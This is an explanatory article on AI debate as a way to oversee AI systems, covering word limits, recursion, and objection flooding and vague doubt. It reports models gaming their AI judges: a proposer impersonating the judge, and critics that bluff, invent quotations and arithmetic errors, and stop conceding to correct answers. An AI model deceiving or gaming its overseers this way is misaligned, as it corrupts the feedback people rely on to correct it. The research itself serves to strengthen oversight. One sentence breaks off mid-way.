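# Rules for AI debate that limit objection flooding and unfocused doubt

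## How AI debate works and why doubt is cheap to raise

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI models argue about an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which one won. Developers can use the verdict to pick an answer or as a reward in training, so that over many debates the models learn to argue in whatever way wins. Debate is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise systems that know more than the people checking them.

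AI debate depends on the honest side winning. If arguing for the truth beats arguing against it when both sides put in similar effort, then training on verdicts pushes the models towards the truth, without the judge needing to know as much as they do. This property is the honest side's advantage, and it is at risk wherever raising a doubt takes less effort than answering it.

### The 2018 proposal

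*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one and neither has to lie. Many later versions have a proposer who gives an answer and a critic who argues that it is wrong, and either may be honest.

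The 2018 paper uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists the beaches, the February weather and the price of flights. Each follows a single line of argument, and switching lines counts as admitting defeat. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

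The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. Irving and his co-authors tried this informally with people arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar has to call it something else, such as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it.

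The judge is instructed that a debater who exposes a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments should win, even if the opponent gave several. Competitive debating among people instead penalises a side that leaves any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues wanted the one-flaw rule because it lets a short debate stand in for a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments. The debaters follow one path through the tree, and because each has an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

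Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, makes this precise. A fast algorithm H takes the place of the human judge, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. If one model offers a statement x and H checks it, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1". These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

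The theorem assumes, though, that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the designer can choose a judge suited to the problem. Such a judge reads every statement exactly and gives irrelevant ones no weight, while a person with only ten minutes misreads some statements and gives some weight to irrelevant ones.

An early sign of trouble came from a small experiment in the same paper, in which a liar was much harder to beat when it didn't have to commit to a specific answer. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to an image classifier, which saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar picked the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could leave its claim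 open and win with any wrong guess. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%.

### Objection flooding and unfocused doubt

In the holiday example, the critic picks one objection and stands by it. In an ordinary written exchange, a critic doesn't have to do this and can avoid it in two obvious ways. One is objection flooding, which means raising more objections than the other side can answer within the judge's limits. The other is unfocused doubt, which means claiming that something is wrong somewhere without naming a step that anyone could check.

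The first tactic is familiar in human debate. In *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a former competitor in American policy debate describes speakers who read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. The former competitor warns that limiting an AI debater's words could lead to something similar. David Africa, a champion debater who has also run AI debate experiments, replied that we can learn more from human formats about how debate fails than about its promise.

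Suppose a proposer has given a correct answer, and the judge will read 600 words of argument about it. The critic uses 240 of them to make twelve unsound objections of 20 words each. A proper reply to each takes 80 words, because the proposer has to explain a step before defending it. The remaining 360 words have room for only four replies, so eight objections are still unanswered when the judge decides.

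This happens because of the ratio between the length of an objection and the length of a reply. Together they take 100 words, so the proposer can answer everything if the critic stops at six objections. With a seventh, there is room for only five replies. Each further objection lengthens the list and uses up words that the proposer needed for replying.

The damage from the eight unanswered objections depends on the judge. Suppose the judge gives each one a 10% chance of being a real error and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one is real is then 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Under the one-flaw rule, the judge should side with the critic against a correct answer, without having found anything wrong with it. The judge can't safely discount the eight just because all four answered objections failed, since the proposer chose which four to answer and a dishonest proposer would have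 chosen the easiest.

An objection like this, which persuades the judge to reject a correct answer without identifying a real error, is a spurious critique. Irving and colleagues had noticed part of the incentive to make one. When the reward depends only on winning or losing, a debater who expects to lose gains from anything that makes the result more random, much as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. Raising a dozen doubtful objections adds that randomness with little effort.

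### The OpenAI human debates of 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the game with people in place of models. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why in *Writeup*. A physicist paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson will give lazy and incorrect answers, and a model that learns from a layperson's judgments has the same incentive. Rules that lead lay judges to reward an honest expert might therefore work for models too.

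Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and the judge had to decide which was correct. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little calculation but a firm understanding of concepts. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

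The team originally planned a less demanding test, in which debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers rushed, but even smart, motivated people who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on it did not judge reliably. The team therefore gave up the statistical comparison and set the 90% bar, because they thought a real advantage for honesty should show in nearly every debate.

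The free-text debates failed because the honest debater could not keep the discussion on the flaw. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or called them too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections had received a reply. Both sides began repeating the most attractive part of their case.

One exchange about a floating iceberg shows how little it takes to raise doubt. The honest debater noted a point of agreement, then asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then demanded to know why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. According to the experimenters, the dishonest debater feigned confusion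 to stall and asked the new question to take control of the conversation. The dishonest debater had said nothing false that anyone could refute, but to return to the original question, the honest debater now had to define a term, deal with the counter-question and ask the original question again, while the judge tried to follow all of it.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the debates, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that she didn't think the judges' reading skills were to blame. If two physicists each tell you that there is a mistake in the other's argument, and you don't know the subject, you can't work out which accusation to pursue by reading closely. The judge has to guess which mistake is real, even though the debaters know. Barnes also pointed out that a dishonest debater could do as much harm by forcing a draw as by winning, since a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

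These debates are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for them, and the case against free text rests mainly on what the team saw in particular debates. Still, if a tactic works for people who are new to the game, a model that trains on the game for thousands of rounds could probably learn it too.

### The imbalance runs both ways

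Attacking is easier than defending in the examples so far, but the OpenAI team also saw the reverse, which suggests that the rules shouldn't protect only the defender. A dishonest debater would often break a problem down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but, within that breakdown, led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this case than when they could build an argument themselves. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, worried that policy debate has known asymmetries between attack and defence. Barnes and colleagues responded by looking for formats that let both debaters make a constructive argument and attack the other's.

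The problem gets worse with long arguments. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. An honest critic facing one can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic says the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases the judge sees a proposer vouching for a complicated argument and a critic doubting it in general terms. Spot checks barely help. In a hypothetical argument with 200 steps and one error, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 95% chance of missing it.

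A dishonest critic can raise so many doubts that a correct answer looks wrong, and a dishonest proposer can obfuscate an argument so that an honest critic has only a vague doubt to offer. If the judge ignores any objection that fails to name a faulty step, dishonest critics can no longer rely on vague doubts, but neither can an honest critic who knows the answer is wrong and can't find the step. If the judge instead holds every unresolved doubt against the proposer, the honest critic wins against the obfuscated argument, but any critic can also win against a sound argument of the same length.

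Recent experiments suggest that AI critics don't inherently flood debates with objections or bluff. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), critics could agree or disagree with a proposer's solutions to coding and logic problems, and a weaker AI judged the solutions. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than when the proposer argued alone, and rejected correct ones about as often. The critics gave concrete grounds, such as an input on which a program failed, and did not fabricate objections to correct answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view without checking it.

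I would not lean on this result too heavily, since</br>

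## Limits on the length and number of claims

The most direct way to stop objection flooding is to limit how much the critic can say. By the end of 2019, the OpenAI team had added such limits to its rules, which Barnes and colleagues describe. In each round, both debaters present an argument at the same time. An argument has two to four claims and must fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words, including the statement it supports. Each debater may then make any number of objections to the other's argument, but together they must fit into another 250 characters.

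Debaters have a length limit whether they are building a case or attacking one, but the limit on the number of claims applies only to building a case. "Claim 2 is false" takes 16 characters, so fourteen such objections can fit. A long list is less useful, though, because a separate rule lets only one disputed objection go forward to the next round. To save space, debaters may number a piece of text and refer back to it by its number. Even so, statements this short were often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters took advantage of that.

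### What a word limit does to flooding

In the earlier example, the critic used 240 of the judge's 600 words to make twelve objections, each of which took 80 words to answer. If the critic is limited to 60 words, it can make three objections of the same length. The proposer can answer them in 240 words, so the judge reads the full exchange in 300 words.

Any limit up to 120 words would work here, since it allows at most six objections, and the proposer has room to answer six. More generally, if each word of objection takes k words to answer and the judge will read L words in total, the proposer can answer every objection as long as the critic gets no more than L/(1 + k) words.

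The critic can influence k by writing shorter objections. "Step 4 does not follow" is five words long, so twelve objections of that length fit into the 60-word limit. If each still takes 80 words to answer, the proposer's 540 words are enough for six replies, and six objections go unanswered. If the judge again gives each of these a 10% chance of being a real error, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, compared with 57% without a limit. A sensible judge would probably give less credit to an objection that comes without a reason. At 2% each, the chance that at least one is real falls to about 11%.

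A word limit makes the critic choose between many unsupported objections and a few supported ones. This protects a correct answer if the judge mostly ignores unsupported objections, but does little if the judge takes them seriously. A limit on the number of objections would stop the critic from filling the word limit with five-word objections, though the critic could then combine several objections and present them as one.

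### A test of word limits in training

The main experiment on word limits comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model tries many answers and training reinforces whatever an AI judge rewards. The usual problem is judge hacking, in which the model happens to find kinds of answer that the judge accepts in error, and training reinforces those too. The researchers can measure this easily in mathematics by comparing final answers with a key that the judge never sees.

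One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. On its own, the judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which the debaters never trained on. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Kenton and colleagues named their protocols after the order of turns. In A, the baseline without a critic, the proposer, Alice, gives a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In AB, the critic, Bob, argues against the solution before the judge decides. In ABA, the proposer also replies to the critic before the judge decides. A further run replaced the judge with the answer key to estimate how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

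The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six of them favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, while the opening solution had no word limit. A debater could exceed the limit, but its reward fell in proportion to the excess, so writing more helped only if it gained the debater enough verdicts to outweigh the penalty. The limit did not apply to private reasoning, which neither the judge nor the opponent could see.

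Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to write remarks as if it were the judge, or an imaginary critic who could find no flaws. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's own explanations eventually shrank from around 3,000 words to 500. With a real critic, the proposer stopped doing this, and its accuracy rose more slowly but reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

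The peaks on the validation problems were 0.726 without a critic, 0.747 with one, and 0.773 with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues express the benefit of debate as the share of the gap between the baseline and the answer key that debate closes:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

The gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy held up afterwards. This matters on tasks with no answer key, where nobody can see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The comparison calls for some caution because it rests on only three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the answer key. Debate also ran at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so some of the delay in judge hacking could come from slower learning.

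### What happened without a limit

The success of debate in this experiment depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed. One would expect this, because a proposer that nearly always loses earns about the same for a right answer as for a wrong one, so training no longer favours right answers. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the debaters. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also saw the critic exploit the judge with spurious critiques, even as the proposer became more accurate.

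It is less clear why the longer critiques won. Kenton and colleagues blame verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to prefer longer text whatever it contains. But a longer critique also has room for more objections, so the critic may have been flooding the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the critic also sees the solution first and can fit the attack to it, whereas the proposer has to prepare for any attack. A word limit reduces all three advantages, so we can't tell from its success which one mattered. The brief account of the unlimited runs doesn't include a count of objections, which might have settled the question.

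The exact limit made little difference between 50 and 150 words. Training progressed similarly and reached similar peaks, so Kenton and colleagues pooled the runs. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. They report no results for limits between 150 words and unlimited length, so the limit at which training breaks down is unknown.

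The critic did not seem to be gradually learning to get around the limit either. In a training run with a 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues matched debaters from one stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%. Neither clearly improved after that.

### Whether judges still prefer longer text

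If verbosity bias explains the collapse, better judges might make the word limit unnecessary. Early model judges had this bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews work from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality, and in some tests preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

Tests of newer judges have produced conflicting results. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. They measured the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice, using MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human ratings. The correlation was practically zero, below 0.011 for every judge. They warn that they tested only one way of asking for a verdict.

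In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used a different test and found a strong bias in some of the same models. The test used 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A second test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type.

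| Judge | Soumik: preference for the longer answer | Soumik: preference for markdown | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

These results may be compatible. Ordinary answers usually differ in quality, and those differences could decide most verdicts even if the judge somewhat prefers longer answers. In Soumik's pairs, the judge has little besides length to go on. A weak judge who cannot tell whether a critique is right is in much the same position, so I expect Soumik's test to be the better guide to debate.

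The direction of the bias also varies. *One Bias After Another* (2026)

 tested models whose job is to score answers, using grade-school mathematics problems. One of them picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was the wordy one, and only 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. Another did better with concise answers, at 81.2% against 56.2%, as *One Bias After Another* also records. Length can make judging harder too. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models that ranked arguments from online debates did best on short arguments, although worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference.

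The judge in the DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is not in the table, but two larger models from the same family favoured longer answers. Verbosity bias may therefore be part of the explanation. If it is the main part, a judge such as Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter answers, should handle much longer critiques. This is worth testing because training pushes a critic towards whatever its particular judge overrates, and the judge's ratings of ordinary answers reveal little about what that would be.

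### How critics behaved within the limit

The word limit kept training stable, but it did not make the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. Under the first, the critic had to act as an honest broker, confirming a correct solution or explaining the one error that changed the answer. Under the second, it had to give the strongest evidence against the solution, and if it found no error, it had to point the judge to the part most worth checking instead of admitting this. Early in training the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did under either set, because conceding to a correct proposer earns almost no reward.

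Some of the late critiques were good. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression, and the answer depended on when a cubic equation has three positive solutions. The proposer relied on a necessary but not sufficient condition for this. The critic pointed out in about 70 words that the cubic has only one real solution at the proposer's chosen value, so the supposed minimum cannot occur. The judge worked through the point and ruled against the proposer.

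Other critiques were bluffs. In another problem, the proposer correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic announced a "single, outcome-changing error" but then made three complaints in about 80 words, claiming that the proposer had applied a condition too widely, rejected x = 1 on contradictory grounds, and failed to show that there were no other solutions. Under AB the proposer cannot reply, so the judge had to answer the complaints. It rejected all three but needed well over a thousand words, so dismissing the doubts still took far more effort than raising them.

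The critic could also add emphasis through formatting, without adding words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The judge was told to ignore persuasive language, but Soumik's results suggest why formatting might work anyway. Four of the five judges in that study strongly preferred markdown, while two human annotators chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on average.

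Subtler rhetoric also fits within a word limit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) defines an anchoring tactic in which a speaker picks one fact from the opening, such as an inconsistency in an alibi, and measures all later evidence against it. The tactic takes at most a sentence or two, and the speaker still answers the opponent.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton dislike the critic's shouting but can tolerate its lies, because after training they discard the critic and keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They judge the method by whether the proposer becomes more accurate, and by that standard the word limit worked. A word limit is not enough if the debate itself is used to choose an answer, because the critic's bluffs then directly affect the verdict.

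### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

The bluffing got worse when the judge was less able to check it. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. The critic then began to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed the critic.

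With the weakened judge, verdicts tracked the truth best when the proposer could rebut the opponent (ABA), less well when the opponent spoke last (AB), and worst when only the proposer spoke (A). The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Accuracy was nearly as high with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal.

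This agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found when they used debate only to label answers, without training on the verdicts. In the pairings where the critic helped the judge, the whole improvement came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals did not change it. They caution that rebuttals could still be useful in training. The DeepMind results suggest that they are when the judge is too weak to deal with a false objection alone.

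In one exchange from the ABA runs, the critic raised an unfocused doubt about the proposer's correct solution to the equations x^y = y^x and y = ¾x. The critic used about 60 words to ask the judge to look closely at the proposer's use of calculus, but named no mistake. The proposer answered in about 70 words that the derivative was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge accepted the solution. This reply was hardly longer than the objection, whereas the reply in the earlier example took 80 words to answer 20. If the doubts were vaguer or more numerous, a proposer under the same word limit as the critic could soon run out of room.

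Some rebuttals were less measured, as proposers also began to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues treat the better verdicts as tentative evidence for adding turns, but acknowledge that neither debater learned to argue as the researchers had hoped.

In another experiment, the critic was instructed to mislead the weakened judge. At first its criticism was vague and pedantic, but later in training it fabricated arithmetic errors. The judge believed these false claims, which made its verdicts less reliable. The proposer's accuracy still reached about the same peak as with an ordinary critic. Training can apparently succeed despite a good deal of dishonest criticism, so long as correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones.

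### What the limit costs an honest critic

A word limit applies to true objections as well as false ones. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth for the judge to follow. In the 60-word example, an honest critic who needs 90 words to explain a flaw can say where it is but not why it matters. To the judge, this may look much like an unsupported objection from a dishonest critic.

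The scoring rule makes the problem harder because the judge decides whether the final answer is correct, and a solution can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The critic therefore has to show that the flaw changes the answer, which takes more words than pointing out the flaw. Otherwise the judge may have to work out the answer independently, and a weak judge may not be able to.

The limit might also affect what the proposer learns. The opening solution can be any length, but the critic gets at most 150 words. If the critic can expose errors that are quick to explain but not errors that take a page, training will mostly discourage the errors that are quick to explain. Accuracy under debate levelled off below what the model reached with the answer key, as one would expect if some errors were getting through. However, Kenton and colleagues do not know why it levelled off, and peak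 accuracy was similar at 50 and 150 words. If short limits were hiding many errors, the 150-word runs should probably have done better.

A separate experiment suggests that space is not the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

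### Limiting objections instead of words

The DeepMind experiment varied the number of words but not the number of objections. Both sets of instructions asked for a single error, but the reward did not enforce this limit. The critic in the geometric sequence problem kept to the wording of the instruction and still raised three complaints. Critics also failed to follow the instruction to confirm correct solutions once the reward favored doing otherwise.

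Other debate experiments have set word limits without limiting the number of points. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, the instructions for a three-round debate set a word limit and forbid closing summaries, but each debater may make as many points as will fit. No published experiment appears to have held the word limit fixed and changed only the number of objections, which would be necessary to separate the effects of flooding from those of verbosity bias. If a critic limited to one objection in 300 words trained as stably as a critic limited to 100 words, the number of objections would be the more likely cause of instability, and honest critics could have more words to explain their objections.

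A limit on the number of objections would be awkward to enforce. A program can count words, but a person or a model has to decide whether a paragraph contains one objection or three. If a model decides, the critic can learn to fool that model just as it learns to fool the judge.

Limits on the proposer's claims have had a little more testing, with poor results. The 2019 rules allowed only two to four claims per argument, partly so that the opponent could focus on one of them. In a related experiment, Kenton and colleagues asked the proposer to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, hoping that small steps would be easier for the judge to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. The judge also still had to check every step, since there was no critic to pick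 out the one that mattered.

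## Narrowing the debate to one disputed step

Short messages don't help much if the judge still has to check every step of a long solution. Recursion removes most of that checking by making one disputed subclaim the whole subject of the next round. The OpenAI team adopted recursion in 2019, after its free-text debates failed.

### How a recursive debate runs

Under the rules Barnes and colleagues describe, each round begins with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. Each debater supports their side with a few short claims and objects to the other's claims. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together.

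Each debater then concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument. A debater that challenges an objection agrees to stake the whole debate on it. The next round covers only one challenged objection and the claim it attacks.

The debate ends when it reaches a set number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain. The judge decides who won the final round, and that debater wins the debate. The judge may read earlier rounds to understand what the final claims mean. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both debaters accept counts as true.

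In the earlier flooding example, a critic made twelve unsound objections and the proposer had room to answer four. Under recursion, the critic can still make all twelve, but the proposer can challenge each in a word. Eleven of them never affect the verdict, and the proposer has the whole next round to answer the twelfth, so extra objections no longer use up its room to reply.

Unfocused doubt also becomes harder to sustain. A critic who says only that something must be wrong has to support this in the next round with its own claims, which the proposer can attack.

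### Halving a long computation

Recursion saves the most work when the argument is a long computation. Suppose a proposer reports the result of a program that runs for 1,048,576 steps, and the critic says the result is wrong. The proposer states what the computer's memory held halfway through. If the critic accepts this state, they examine the second half next; otherwise, they examine the first. Either way, the half they examine starts from a state both accept and ends in one they dispute, so they can repeat the process. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute. After twenty rounds, only one step remains for the judge to check, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

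Irving and colleagues proposed this method for simulations. It works only if the simulation involves no chance and the honest critic knows in each round which half is wrong. A critic who guessed would reach a single faulty step in about one in a million debates.

For ordinary programs, a critic can meet this condition by running the program too. *opML* (2024) uses the same search to settle disputes about machine-learning programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The two parties run the same program, find the first instruction after which their results differ, and submit it to a small program on the blockchain that checks which result is correct.

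Flooding can return if many parties can join the dispute. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version in which a referee repeats the search until all remaining parties agree, eliminating at least one party each time. The honest party's work can therefore grow in proportion to the number of parties, and an attacker can add to that work by entering many false results. AI debate avoids this problem by having only two debaters.

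### Counting primes and reviewing code

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a dispute about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The dishonest debater claims nine, and the honest debater correctly objects that there are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. In the next round, they dispute the number of primes up to 10. The dishonest debater claims five, and the honest debater says four. In the final round, the dishonest debater claims there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater says there is only one.

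If "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10, the judge has five numbers to check, and only 7 is prime. The rest of the dishonest count can be accurate, with four primes between 10 and 20 and three up to 5. The honest debater has no reason to object to those figures, so the judge doesn't spend time on them.

Disputes outside mathematics rarely divide so neatly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a piece of software. A second system reviews the code and objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing each step it takes with that input. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, and says that the library function behaves differently from the trace. The first system cites the library's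 documentation. The reviewer replies that the software runs on a different version of the library from the one documented.

The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code. If the version matches the documentation, the system that wrote the code wins, although the judge has learned nothing directly about the other functions. The verdict is good evidence that the code as a whole is correct only if the reviewer chose the strongest objection available, because a reviewer who missed a serious bug elsewhere would also lose.

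### What the PSPACE result promises

Halving also helps explain why debate with perfect play can decide every problem in PSPACE, where memory is limited but running time is not. A memory of 300 bits can be in 2³⁰⁰ states, so a program can run for about that many steps before it has to repeat one. Nobody could read a record of such a run, but 300 rounds of halving narrow it to one step, and the judge reads only one new 300-bit state in each round. The judge's work therefore grows polynomially even when the number of steps in the computation grows exponentially.

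This form of debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE. A computer could work out who wins under perfect play by trying every possible exchange in turn, and Barnes and colleagues point out that this takes only as much memory as a single transcript.

The theorem limits the judge's work but not the debaters'. In the 300-bit example, the proposer has to know the state after 2²⁹⁹ steps, and the critic has to know whether the proposer is right. No physical computer could run the program that far. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and do not expect AI models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hoped that a model might understand a subject well enough to know the answer without working through the long argument a person would need, and could then explain only the disputed part.

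By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought this hope was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only polynomial computation, the class of problems shrinks from PSPACE to MA. A problem is in MA if a correct "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a fast checker can verify using random numbers. The debaters could then write out the whole argument. Recursion may still spare the judge from reading all of it, which is valuable when the judge is a person with little time, but this gain is much smaller than the one the theorem seems to offer.

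### Who chooses the step

In the halving example the critic chooses the next step, so an honest critic who knows where the flaw is can go straight to it. A dishonest critic attacking a correct argument can instead look for a point the judge is likely to get wrong. Suppose the judge would wrongly uphold one of the critic's twelve objections. A critic who knew the judge's weaknesses would always pick that objection, while a random draw would pick it one time in twelve. A long list of objections no longer overwhelms the proposer, but it still gives the critic more chances to find one that fools the judge.

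Barnes and colleagues did not settle on a method for choosing which objection to debate in 2019. To be cautious, they let the dishonest debater choose, since an honest debater who wins under that rule should also win under a more favorable one. This works as a test but not as a rule for training, where nobody knows which debater is dishonest. The honest debater has some protection, because the choice is restricted to objections that one side raised and the other challenged. But it must still avoid making even one careless objection, because the dishonest debater will make the whole debate about it.

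A fairer option is to have each debater propose a step and choose between the two at random. Barnes and Christiano found that this allows looping, in which the dishonest debater returns to the same question whenever it wins the draw. If the honest debater must win 20 draws in a row to reach a step that the judge can check, and each loss sends the debate back to the start, the debate will take about 2.1 million rounds on average. Their remedy was to make debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose.

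In a newer proposal, the critic draws the step at random, with odds that depend on the argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the proposer breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining the subclaims. In the paper's example, the claim is that a statistical assumption is justified, and the rule is that most published papers on the subject must support it.

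Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 support the assumption. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 of them do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding an error. If the proposer instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single error is enough to change the result, and the critic's chance of finding it may be only 1 in 50. The critic can then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the proposer loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit.

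The general method gives each subclaim a weight. If reversing a set of subclaims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The critic finds the weights with the smallest total, ρ, and draws a subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, correcting all of the proposer's false subclaims would change it, so their weights add up to at least 1. The critic therefore draws a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

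If ρ is at most 4 in every round, a dishonest proposer loses a five-round debate with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Debate spares the judge from checking every final claim, of which there could be 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion. But a single debate may let a false answer through 99.9% of the time, and the judge might need about 3,000 debates on the same question to have a 95% chance of catching it. An honest proposer with a suitable breakdown wins every time, so repeating the debate doesn't cause correct answers to be rejected.

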